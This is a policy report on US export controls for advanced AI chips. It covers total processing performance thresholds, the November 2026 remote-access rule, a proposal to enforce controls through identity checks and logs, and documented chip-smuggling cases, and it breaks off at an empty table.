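# Enforcing AI chip export controls through identity checks, administrator access controls and logs

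## AI chip export controls and the proposal to enforce them through access

The United States limits where companies may send the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these limits under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The limits have mostly applied to the hardware itself, based on the type of chip, the destination country and the buyer. A more recent proposal would extend them to access by requiring whoever runs controlled chips to verify the identity of everyone who connects to them, restrict what administrators can do, and keep records that an auditor can inspect.

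The chip controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and Macau. BIS tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wrote that China wants advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also wrote that such models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

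The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a dispute in Washington over whether the controls on advanced chips work. Some people want to drop them because sales may keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers and bans may push China to build its own chips. Others reply that sales would fill gaps that Chinese chipmakers cannot yet fill themselves. The service adds that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance.

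US policy has gone back and forth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), judged that H200 sales help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term and do not appear to slow China's effort to replace American chips. By November 17, 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping this family of chips to China, according to The Straits Times's *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Its interim chief executive did not explain why.

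Licensed sales require someone to track what the buyer does next, a problem that a flat ban mostly avoids. The think tank Center for a New American Security argues that the narrower the rules are, the more it matters that licenses go only to approved recipients and that someone monitors those recipients continuously (CNAS, 2025).

### Exports, reexports and transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States. The bureau's plain-language guidance describes a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, so American rules can still apply to a chip sent from Singapore to Malaysia. The bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user inside the same foreign country. Read literally, this definition does not require the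 item to move.

A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export, reexport or transfer an item, and it can carry conditions. The end user is the person or company that uses the item, and the end use is the purpose it serves. According to BIS licensing guidance, an item that could otherwise go to a country without a license may still need one because of its end user or end use.

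License decisions for AI chips depend heavily on who owns the buyer. The rules single out companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (a list that the EAR calls Country Group D:5), and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. This report calls both "restricted companies". After the 2023 rule, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrated the effect with two hypothetical sales of H100s to Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably refuse a license if the buyer were a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, but would probably grant one if it were a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud.

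### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS relies mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the step that a neural network repeats more than any other, and the "twice" is there because it counts as two operations. In simpler terms:

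TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The datasheet (Nvidia, 2023) lists a larger figure for the same version of the H100, 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the standard rate by skipping work where a network's data contains zeros (Nvidia, 2022). TPP counts performance on dense data, so the calculation uses half of 1,979. The version of the H100 that fits a standard expansion slot is slower, and the same calculation from its datasheet figure gives a TPP of 12,104.

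A chip does more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. BIS takes the highest product of speed and bit length across all bit lengths, so a company cannot get a lower figure by choosing a different bit length. The choice makes almost no difference for the H100. In Nvidia's preliminary figures, it runs 8-bit operations at twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so the two products are equal.

As CSET explained, a data center chip needs a regular license for the controlled destinations once its total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800. The H100 has more than three times that. A weaker chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs a license if it has enough performance per square millimeter of silicon. BIS may have worried that Chinese firms would otherwise buy weaker chips in bulk. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it falls under the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review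 of sales to China.

TPP also adds up across chips. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed a total TPP of 12 million, the threshold for BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026.

### Who has access to a rented cluster

Most people who use H100 chips do so remotely. The chips sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, and a fast network joins the servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. The company that runs the data center, called the operator, rents some of the machines to customers, who log in over the internet, upload their code and data, and download the results. A customer training a model may use hundreds of chips for weeks without sending an employee to the data center.

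The operator's administrators, who may be employees or contractors, have much more power than any customer. They install software, open and close accounts, assign machines, and deal with breakdowns. An administrator with broad rights can often create a new account, give it a block of servers and, in a badly configured system, erase the record of doing so. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when its main system is off.

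Chip and server makers can also have access. They send updates for the low-level software inside their products, and their engineers may connect remotely to diagnose faults. These connections can come from another country and may carry rights close to an administrator's.

One company seldom owns, runs and uses an entire data center. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a summary of a rule that BIS has since withdrawn, notes that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the servers, manage their digital security and use the computing power. A license that names the owner of the servers may therefore name a party that does not know who is logged in to them.

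Authentication establishes who is connecting, for example with a password and a physical security key. Authorization determines what that person may do once connected. Logging records who connected, when, from where and what they did.

Identity checks, access controls and logs can fail separately. If a thief logs in with an administrator's stolen password and security key, the identity check wrongly accepts the thief, but the other two work as designed. The access controls grant the thief the administrator's rights, and the log records the administrator's name.

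### What happens after delivery

BIS decides on a license once, using what the applicant tells it about the buyer and the intended use. The chips then run for years, during which the operator can take on new customers, sell the business, hire a contractor or move the servers.

CNAS (2024) observed that exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way of knowing who holds AI chips after export, which was one reason the controls applied to whole countries without regard to individual users.

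Other chips stay at the location listed in their paperwork. *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), by the law firm Torres Trade Law in The Legal 500, describes an American chip that sits lawfully in an overseas data center while a customer in a restricted country logs in and rents its computing power. A customs officer inspecting that data center would find every chip in place.

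For years the rules did little about this. BIS took the view that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power ships no hardware, software or technology to the customer. CSET pointed out in 2023 that restricted companies could no longer buy advanced chips for their own data centers abroad but could still rent time on such chips from cloud companies, including American ones.

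BIS moved against large-scale renting of this kind with the November 2026 rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply even to chips already in place when their use changes. The Institute for Security and Technology had described restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking single shipments to managing how computing power accumulates and who uses it over time. Shipping documents are of little help with that, and the useful evidence is in the operator's account records and system logs, both of which the operator controls.

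### Guccione's proposal

In *Building Cybersecurity into the Foundation of AI Export Controls*, an opinion article for the US government technology news outlet MeriTalk, Darren Guccione argues that restrictions on physical transfer leave licensed chips open to diversion through credential compromise (an outsider using a stolen password, key or login session), insider misuse and unauthorized administrative access. He concludes that export compliance should also cover how people get access to the hardware, from installation through configuration, maintenance and remote administration to decommissioning.

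The proposal relies mainly on continuous identity verification, privileged access controls and real-time monitoring. Under continuous verification, the system keeps checking after login that the user is the right person and is connecting under approved conditions. This is part of zero trust, a design in which users are not trusted just because they are inside the network. Privileged access management (PAM) covers the tools and rules for granting, limiting, monitoring and withdrawing administrator rights.

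Guccione would apply these controls to every organization with operational control over the hardware: manufacturers, exporters, integrators, cloud operators, data center administrators, maintenance providers and anyone who manages the machines remotely. Each would have to show who has access, what privileges they hold, where they connect from and whether their actions comply with the license. To verify this, Guccione asks for annual audits and attestations, independent validation that the zero-trust, PAM and encryption measures work, and retention of access logs and session records for regulators. Policymakers could then require a certain level of security before an organization receives the technology.

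Some of the listed measures are only loosely connected to export control. Guccione points to frameworks such as FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, and SOC 2 Type 2, an audit of a company's security practices over time. These help show whether an organization protects its systems well, but they were not designed to detect whether a customer has a Chinese parent company. Similarly, the proposed quantum-resistant encryption would protect export data from eavesdroppers but would not identify who rents the chips.

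Guccione is chief executive and co-founder of Keeper Security, which sells password management and privileged access software. A rule requiring such software would expand the company's market. That interest does not make his argument wrong, and CNAS, which sells no such product, also wants continuous monitoring of license recipients. But the article offers little evidence beyond survey figures on how organizations rate these tools, and it describes no case of someone using a stolen login to divert a controlled chip's computing power.

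Its central claim is that these controls make export restrictions "technically enforceable, not just legally binding". Under a legally binding restriction, the operator promises not to serve restricted companies, and BIS can punish a breach if it finds out. Technical enforcement should mean that a forbidden connection fails regardless of what anyone has promised.

Only the proposal's identity checks and limits on administrators can block a connection as it happens. Logs and annual audits make it more likely that someone will notice a violation later, but enforcement then still depends on a penalty.

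The larger difficulty is that in an ordinary data center, the operator runs the software that is supposed to refuse access. All three of Guccione's routes involve access that the operator does not want. The article does not address an operator that gives a restricted company a valid account under another name, with the right permissions and a clean log. Of the measures listed, only independent validation might catch this, and only if the validator can see more than the operator chooses to show.

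## How restricted chips and their computing power reach banned users

Most of the diversion that prosecutors, journalists and researchers have documented involves physical shipments, whereas Guccione's proposal is mainly about logins. Restricted chips or their computing power can reach a banned user in six ways. Smugglers can redirect the chips on their way to the buyer, or someone can remove them from a data center after installation. A restricted company can rent time on the chips without moving them. An outsider can log in with stolen credentials, an employee can misuse genuine access, or the operator can arrange or tolerate the diversion itself. The evidence is good for some routes and thin for others, and a large case can involve several at once.

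### Diversion in shipment

A seller ships chips to a buyer in the United States or in a country they can be exported to without a license, and the paperwork names that buyer as the end user. The chips then go on to China, often through a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others), and each shipment can look ordinary by itself.

In the best-documented example, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025. According to a US Attorney's release (EIN Presswire, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*), Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Hao Global had been inactive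 for a decade before it began buying chips, operating out of a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of those chips reached China, less than a third of the headline figure. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the number at 1,776 H100s, based on the plea deal. Reports of smuggling cases often give only the larger kind of figure, the value of everything the defendants bought or tried to buy.

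Prosecutors in the same operation charged Fanyue Gong, whose workers allegedly replaced Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Covering Katy News reports that an undercover agent watched the relabeling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025 and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

A larger case began on October 1, 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order from the indictment, for 27 servers with H100 chips at a price of about $7.6 million. That is 216 chips if each server held the usual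 eight. A packing list gave the servers' destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, prosecutors say, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

At the time, the United States did not require a license to send such servers to Malaysia or Singapore, so the first leg would have been legal if the stated buyer had been real. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Lui has not been convicted.

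Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida front company called Janford Realtor to buy chips for China (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Janford had never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Epoch AI counts 400 chips in the case, all A100s, the generation before the H100, with the combined computing power of about 126 H100s.

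By mid-November 2026, the US government counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Few of the cases have reached sentencing, and the only sentence on record in this group is far below the 20-year maximum for conspiring to break the export control law. A California federal court gave a Chinese national a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough (2026), *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

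### Operator complicity

Lui's alleged scheme deceived the chip manufacturers about who the customer was. In the biggest US case, the supposed customer was allegedly part of the scheme.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment, unsealed in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. News reports identify the company as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors have not charged the company, and it denies knowing of the scheme.

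According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers the defendants had Company-1 order ended up there, but the only amount they explicitly place in China is at least $510 million worth, sent in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

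To get past inspections, the defendants also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers at warehouses that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, after the real machines had allegedly left. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

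Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* cites reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

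According to prosecutors, Company-1 claimed to operate the servers but never did. Yet everyone else relied on it for the facts. Its executives allegedly helped write the false records that named it as the end user, and inspectors went to its warehouses to check. If Super Micro had also asked for access logs, the same executives would have supplied them.

### Removal after installation

Servers can also be diverted after a genuine installation. An operator might put them to use, pass an inspection, and later sell some of them or move them to another country, even though the export paperwork was accurate at delivery.

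The public evidence for this is weak. In the prosecutions above, the defendants allegedly sent hardware on without first using it. The nearest evidence is a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, which policy analyst Gregory Allen described in written testimony to the House science committee. The investigation found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. An inspector who checked those numbers against a delivery list would have found no discrepancy. The same trick would hide the removal of a server that had spent a year in a real data center, so an absence of confirmed cases may partly reflect how hard they are to detect.

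### Rental by a restricted company

When a restricted company rents computing power, only data has to cross a border. The company signs a contract with a foreign operator, either directly or through a subsidiary it has set up abroad.

Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and bring the models home. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had earlier rented servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the Malaysian data center company asked its client to register in Malaysia. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

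The operator in that account apparently knew who its client was. An identity check would have found a newly registered Malaysian company, which the operator had suggested setting up.

Much of this rental business was legal before the November 2026 rule, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening, as Epoch AI noted in April 2026, so it was not diversion in the strict sense. Companies were still building data centers for it this fall. Hindustan Times, citing the New York Times, describes one in Malaysia that is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers and is expected to serve a Chinese technology giant.

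Intermediaries can make the customer harder to identify. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation, which found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips on to companies in Southeast Asia.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under investigation for possible smuggling and also has a rental business that may have been legal. According to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. The article draws on an October 2025 New York Times investigation, which found that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese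 companies or re-exported them to China. Megaspeed's revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press.

Later counts are higher. Abhishek Chakraborty of The Indian Express, citing trade records in the New York Times, reports that a Malaysian affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. The figures cover different companies and periods, so they should not be added together.

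In late 2024, US Commerce Department investigators reportedly found unopened boxes of new Nvidia chips at a facility of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. This points toward smuggling, because chips lose value quickly and a company that rents out computing power has a strong reason to install them at once. But the boxes could have been waiting for power, cooling or networking equipment, and the find does not prove where the chips went next.

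Bloomberg, which Epoch AI quotes, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for could be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI puts the number that reached China anywhere from zero to 50,000.

Megaspeed has reportedly rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. This may have been legal as long as Megaspeed was not acting on behalf of a Chinese entity, so it matters who owns Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Chakraborty also cites a CNBC report that Alibaba secretly provided much of Speedmatrix's funding through shell companies.

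The official response took about two years. According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Malaysian affiliate reportedly kept buying equipment for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list.

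The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List on November 23, 2026. Sellers need a license to supply these companies with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any diversion had occurred.

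Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China, and in November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to carry out a full census of its chips. Nvidia has said its checks found no Chinese shareholders and no evidence of diversion. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, also said there was no evidence of Megaspeed-related hardware leaving the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, but Malaysian officials are still examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any. Singapore's prime minister said police investigated Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Singapore is still investigating the company. US authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed by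 mid-November.

A credible census could settle the question of the 50,000 chips, as long as someone checks the chips themselves rather than the stickers on the boxes. It would not show who had logged in to the other chips.

### Estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of it. The estimate excludes time rented on chips abroad.

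Epoch AI combined two methods to make the estimate. The first starts from chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second starts from the gray market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI ran thousands of random draws for each method and averaged the results, with more weight on the first method.

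Both methods depend on guesses that are hard to check. The first relies mainly on a guess about the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, chosen partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were 10%, the total would be far higher, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is not enough to determine the share.

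Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations, with about 141,000 from Super Micro and about 111,000 from Megaspeed. The Super Micro case has produced a single guilty plea so far, and the Megaspeed case has produced no US charges. Epoch AI allows for this by giving each case its own range, but a clean result from Megaspeed's census would still remove a large part of the evidence.

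Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI's own figure for that year is 169,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI modeled its gray-market method on CNAS's. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

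Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on journalists or informants. Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records in September 2026, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but rarely by a factor of six.

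Shipment records that name the chips capture very little of this. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. In six months of Chinese government records, it also found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts.

Nvidia has argued that smuggling on a useful scale is impractical. In Maruccia's report, its spokesman John Rizzo said that data centers are too complex to build from smuggled parts and that Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. These obstacles surely raise the buyers' costs, but they have evidently not deterred them, since even the low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000 H100-equivalents.

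### Stolen logins and insider misuse

Guccione's proposal most directly addresses the remaining two routes, credential compromise and insider misuse. In a credential compromise, an intruder runs work on a customer's account, usually until the customer notices missing machines or an unexpected bill. In insider misuse, an administrator assigns idle servers to a friend or a paying buyer without the operator's approval. Insider misuse can go on for longer because the administrator may also be responsible for detecting it.

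The cases above involve hardware and rental contracts. Epoch AI's figures count only chips that moved, so they would not include computing time used through a stolen login. Thieves do steal computing time in other settings, most often by taking over cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Attackers can therefore get in and run heavy workloads before anyone stops them, but this is only a partial guide to export controls. Mining splits into small independent tasks and earns money from the first hour, while training a large model needs many linked chips for weeks and a lot of data that the thief has to upload unnoticed.

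The Super Micro indictment alleges that two insiders, Liaw and Chang, used their positions in the company to get orders approved and deceived its compliance team. This required authority over sales, and an administrator's login would not have helped them.

The difference in scale is large. Suppose that a thief controls an account with 64 H100s for 72 hours:

64 chips × 72 hours = 4,608 chip-hours

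Now suppose that a restricted company rents 758 H100s, just enough to cross the threshold in the November 2026 rule, for a 30-day month:

758 chips × 720 hours = 545,760 chip-hours

The rental provides about 118 times as much computing as the theft, and the rented cluster would do the thief's three days of computing in about six hours. Smuggled chips provide even more. The 1,776 H100s in Hsu's plea deal could supply almost 1.3 million chip-hours in a month, and their owner could keep using them after that.

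An administrator who quietly kept 64 chips for a year would get 560,640 chip-hours, slightly more than the month's rental. That would be too few chips for a training run that needs hundreds at once, but enough to run or adapt an existing model.

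## What United States rules require about access to exported chips

The rules on remote use of chips were vague while Megaspeed and similar companies were building up their stock, so it was unclear whether renting chips to a Chinese company counted as diversion. In 2009 BIS told a cloud company that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. By November 2026 it expected chip sellers to find out who owned the customers of the data centers they supplied. BIS has done much less about what happens once a customer has an account. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest in specifying how data centers should secure themselves, but BIS never enforced it.

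### The 2009 opinion on cloud computing

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing. It described a service whose customers ran programs over the internet and whose provider could not see what the programs did. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity is not itself subject to the EAR, the position quoted earlier. The provider therefore did not need to ask about a customer's nationality.

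BIS also considered who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. The provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. The customer cannot be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. On this reading, nobody had an exporter's duty to screen the download.

A provider still exports something when it sends controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the system, to a customer. An American provider also needs a license for any service that it knows will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS used the same standard in its November 2026 rule. But a provider that cannot see its customers' programs will rarely know much about them.

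The opinion also dealt with an older limit on who could use an exported computer. An exception called APP let exporters ship some computers without an individual license, but it barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them in person or remotely. The company argued that a cloud spreads work over many machines, so a provider cannot tell which one a given person is using. BIS accepted this and decided that the limit applied only where a provider could distinguish access to individual systems. In that case, it applied even if the provider used the machine for a service outside the EAR.

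That obstacle is much smaller for large AI customers. Someone training a model usually gets particular servers for days or weeks, and the operator's scheduling software has to track which ones. The obstacle remains for the many people who send short requests to a model running on shared machines.

BIS limited its answer to the facts in the company's letter, which differ greatly from renting out a cluster of H100s. Companies nevertheless treated the opinion as the general rule for cloud computing. It did not require identity checks, administrator controls or logs, and providers did not have to prove anything except in the weapons cases.

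### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with some exceptions. Buyers in 18 allied and partner countries could receive chips freely. Other buyers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

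For large data centers elsewhere, BIS planned to approve operators in advance. Mondaq describes two kinds of approval. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for universal approval, which would let them build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries without applying again. Companies from other countries could apply for national approval, which would cover specified places up to a specified scale.

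Holders of the universal approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Under the conditions BIS attached to the approval, they also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country. BIS would therefore have had at least a paper record of where the large operators kept their chips.

An approved operator had to follow these conditions to keep its status, as the Census Bureau explained to exporters in *New BIS License Types C76*. The security conditions reportedly started from FedRAMP High, FedRAMP's strictest tier, and added a yearly outside assessment, staff vetting and a documented chain of custody for the chips.

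If so, this was the closest BIS has come to what Guccione wants. FedRAMP takes its controls from a federal catalog that covers how a system identifies its users, how much power administrators have, and which events it logs. The operator would have had to show an outside assessor every year that the controls worked. But the assessor would have tested the operator's security, not its choice of customers.

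Nobody found out how well these conditions would have worked. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, but the baseline security obligations for approved data centers were not due to begin until January 15, 2026. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The conditions were still in the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, and BIS formally removed them that November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's new rule as stating that the old one "has never been enforced".

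In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a seller still needed a license to ship advanced chips to any restricted company, wherever the chips were going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule, so it still applied after that rule was abandoned.

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

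The security obligations in the Diffusion Rule were due to begin on January 15, 2026. A different BIS rule took effect that day, allowing case-by-case review of H200 sales to China. It also sets conditions on access, but much lighter ones.

The seller must submit a nine-part certification with its license application or before export. Some parts protect American supply. For example, the total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers of the same product. The parts of the Bureau of Industry and Security's certification that concern access are these:

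- The seller obtains a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping military users, weapons programs and certain blacklisted parties from using the chips remotely, and submits it to BIS.
- The seller lists the intended remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is based there.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller verifies that the buyer will not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the trained model) to anyone whom the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. The buyer must also not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.
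- The seller describes the physical security at the buyer's site.

The rule allows Chinese customers, so the buyer has to screen for military ties, which are harder to see than nationality. The list of remote users is the most useful item because it gives BIS names to check against its own intelligence. But the list covers "intended" users at the time of the application. The rule sets no schedule for updating it, although BIS could add one as a condition of a particular license.

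The certification does not cover the buyer's administrators, and the buyer does not have to keep access logs, so BIS would have no direct way to compare the people on the list with the people who log in. BIS wrote of "rigorous" screening by the buyer in the preamble, but the certification calls for a description of the buyer's procedures.

BIS also wrote that it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by any method it considers appropriate. These checks could be thorough or minimal, and American inspectors cannot freely visit data centers in China.

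The same rule requires a stronger check of the chips than of their users. Before export, an independent laboratory based in the United States must test a sample of the chips and confirm their performance figures. The lab must have no stake in any party to the sale. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) described this as verifying "performance and security", but under the rule the lab confirms only technical specifications, such as TPP and memory bandwidth. BIS thus gets an independent measurement of how fast the chips are, but it relies on the buyer's account of who will use them, passed on by a company that wants to make the sale.

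BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies produce these estimates by formula, so they are only rough, but an accurate list of a cloud company's remote users would surely take longer than 17 minutes to compile.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

The H200 rule applies only to sales to China and Macau that go through licensing. It did not cover a Chinese company renting H100s in Malaysia, which was the larger business. BIS dealt with such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule published on November 19, 2026. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

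A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The usual license exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

The earlier figure of 758 H100s comes from dividing the threshold by the chip's TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

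That many chips fill 95 standard servers. BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware itself, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) did so for several products:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
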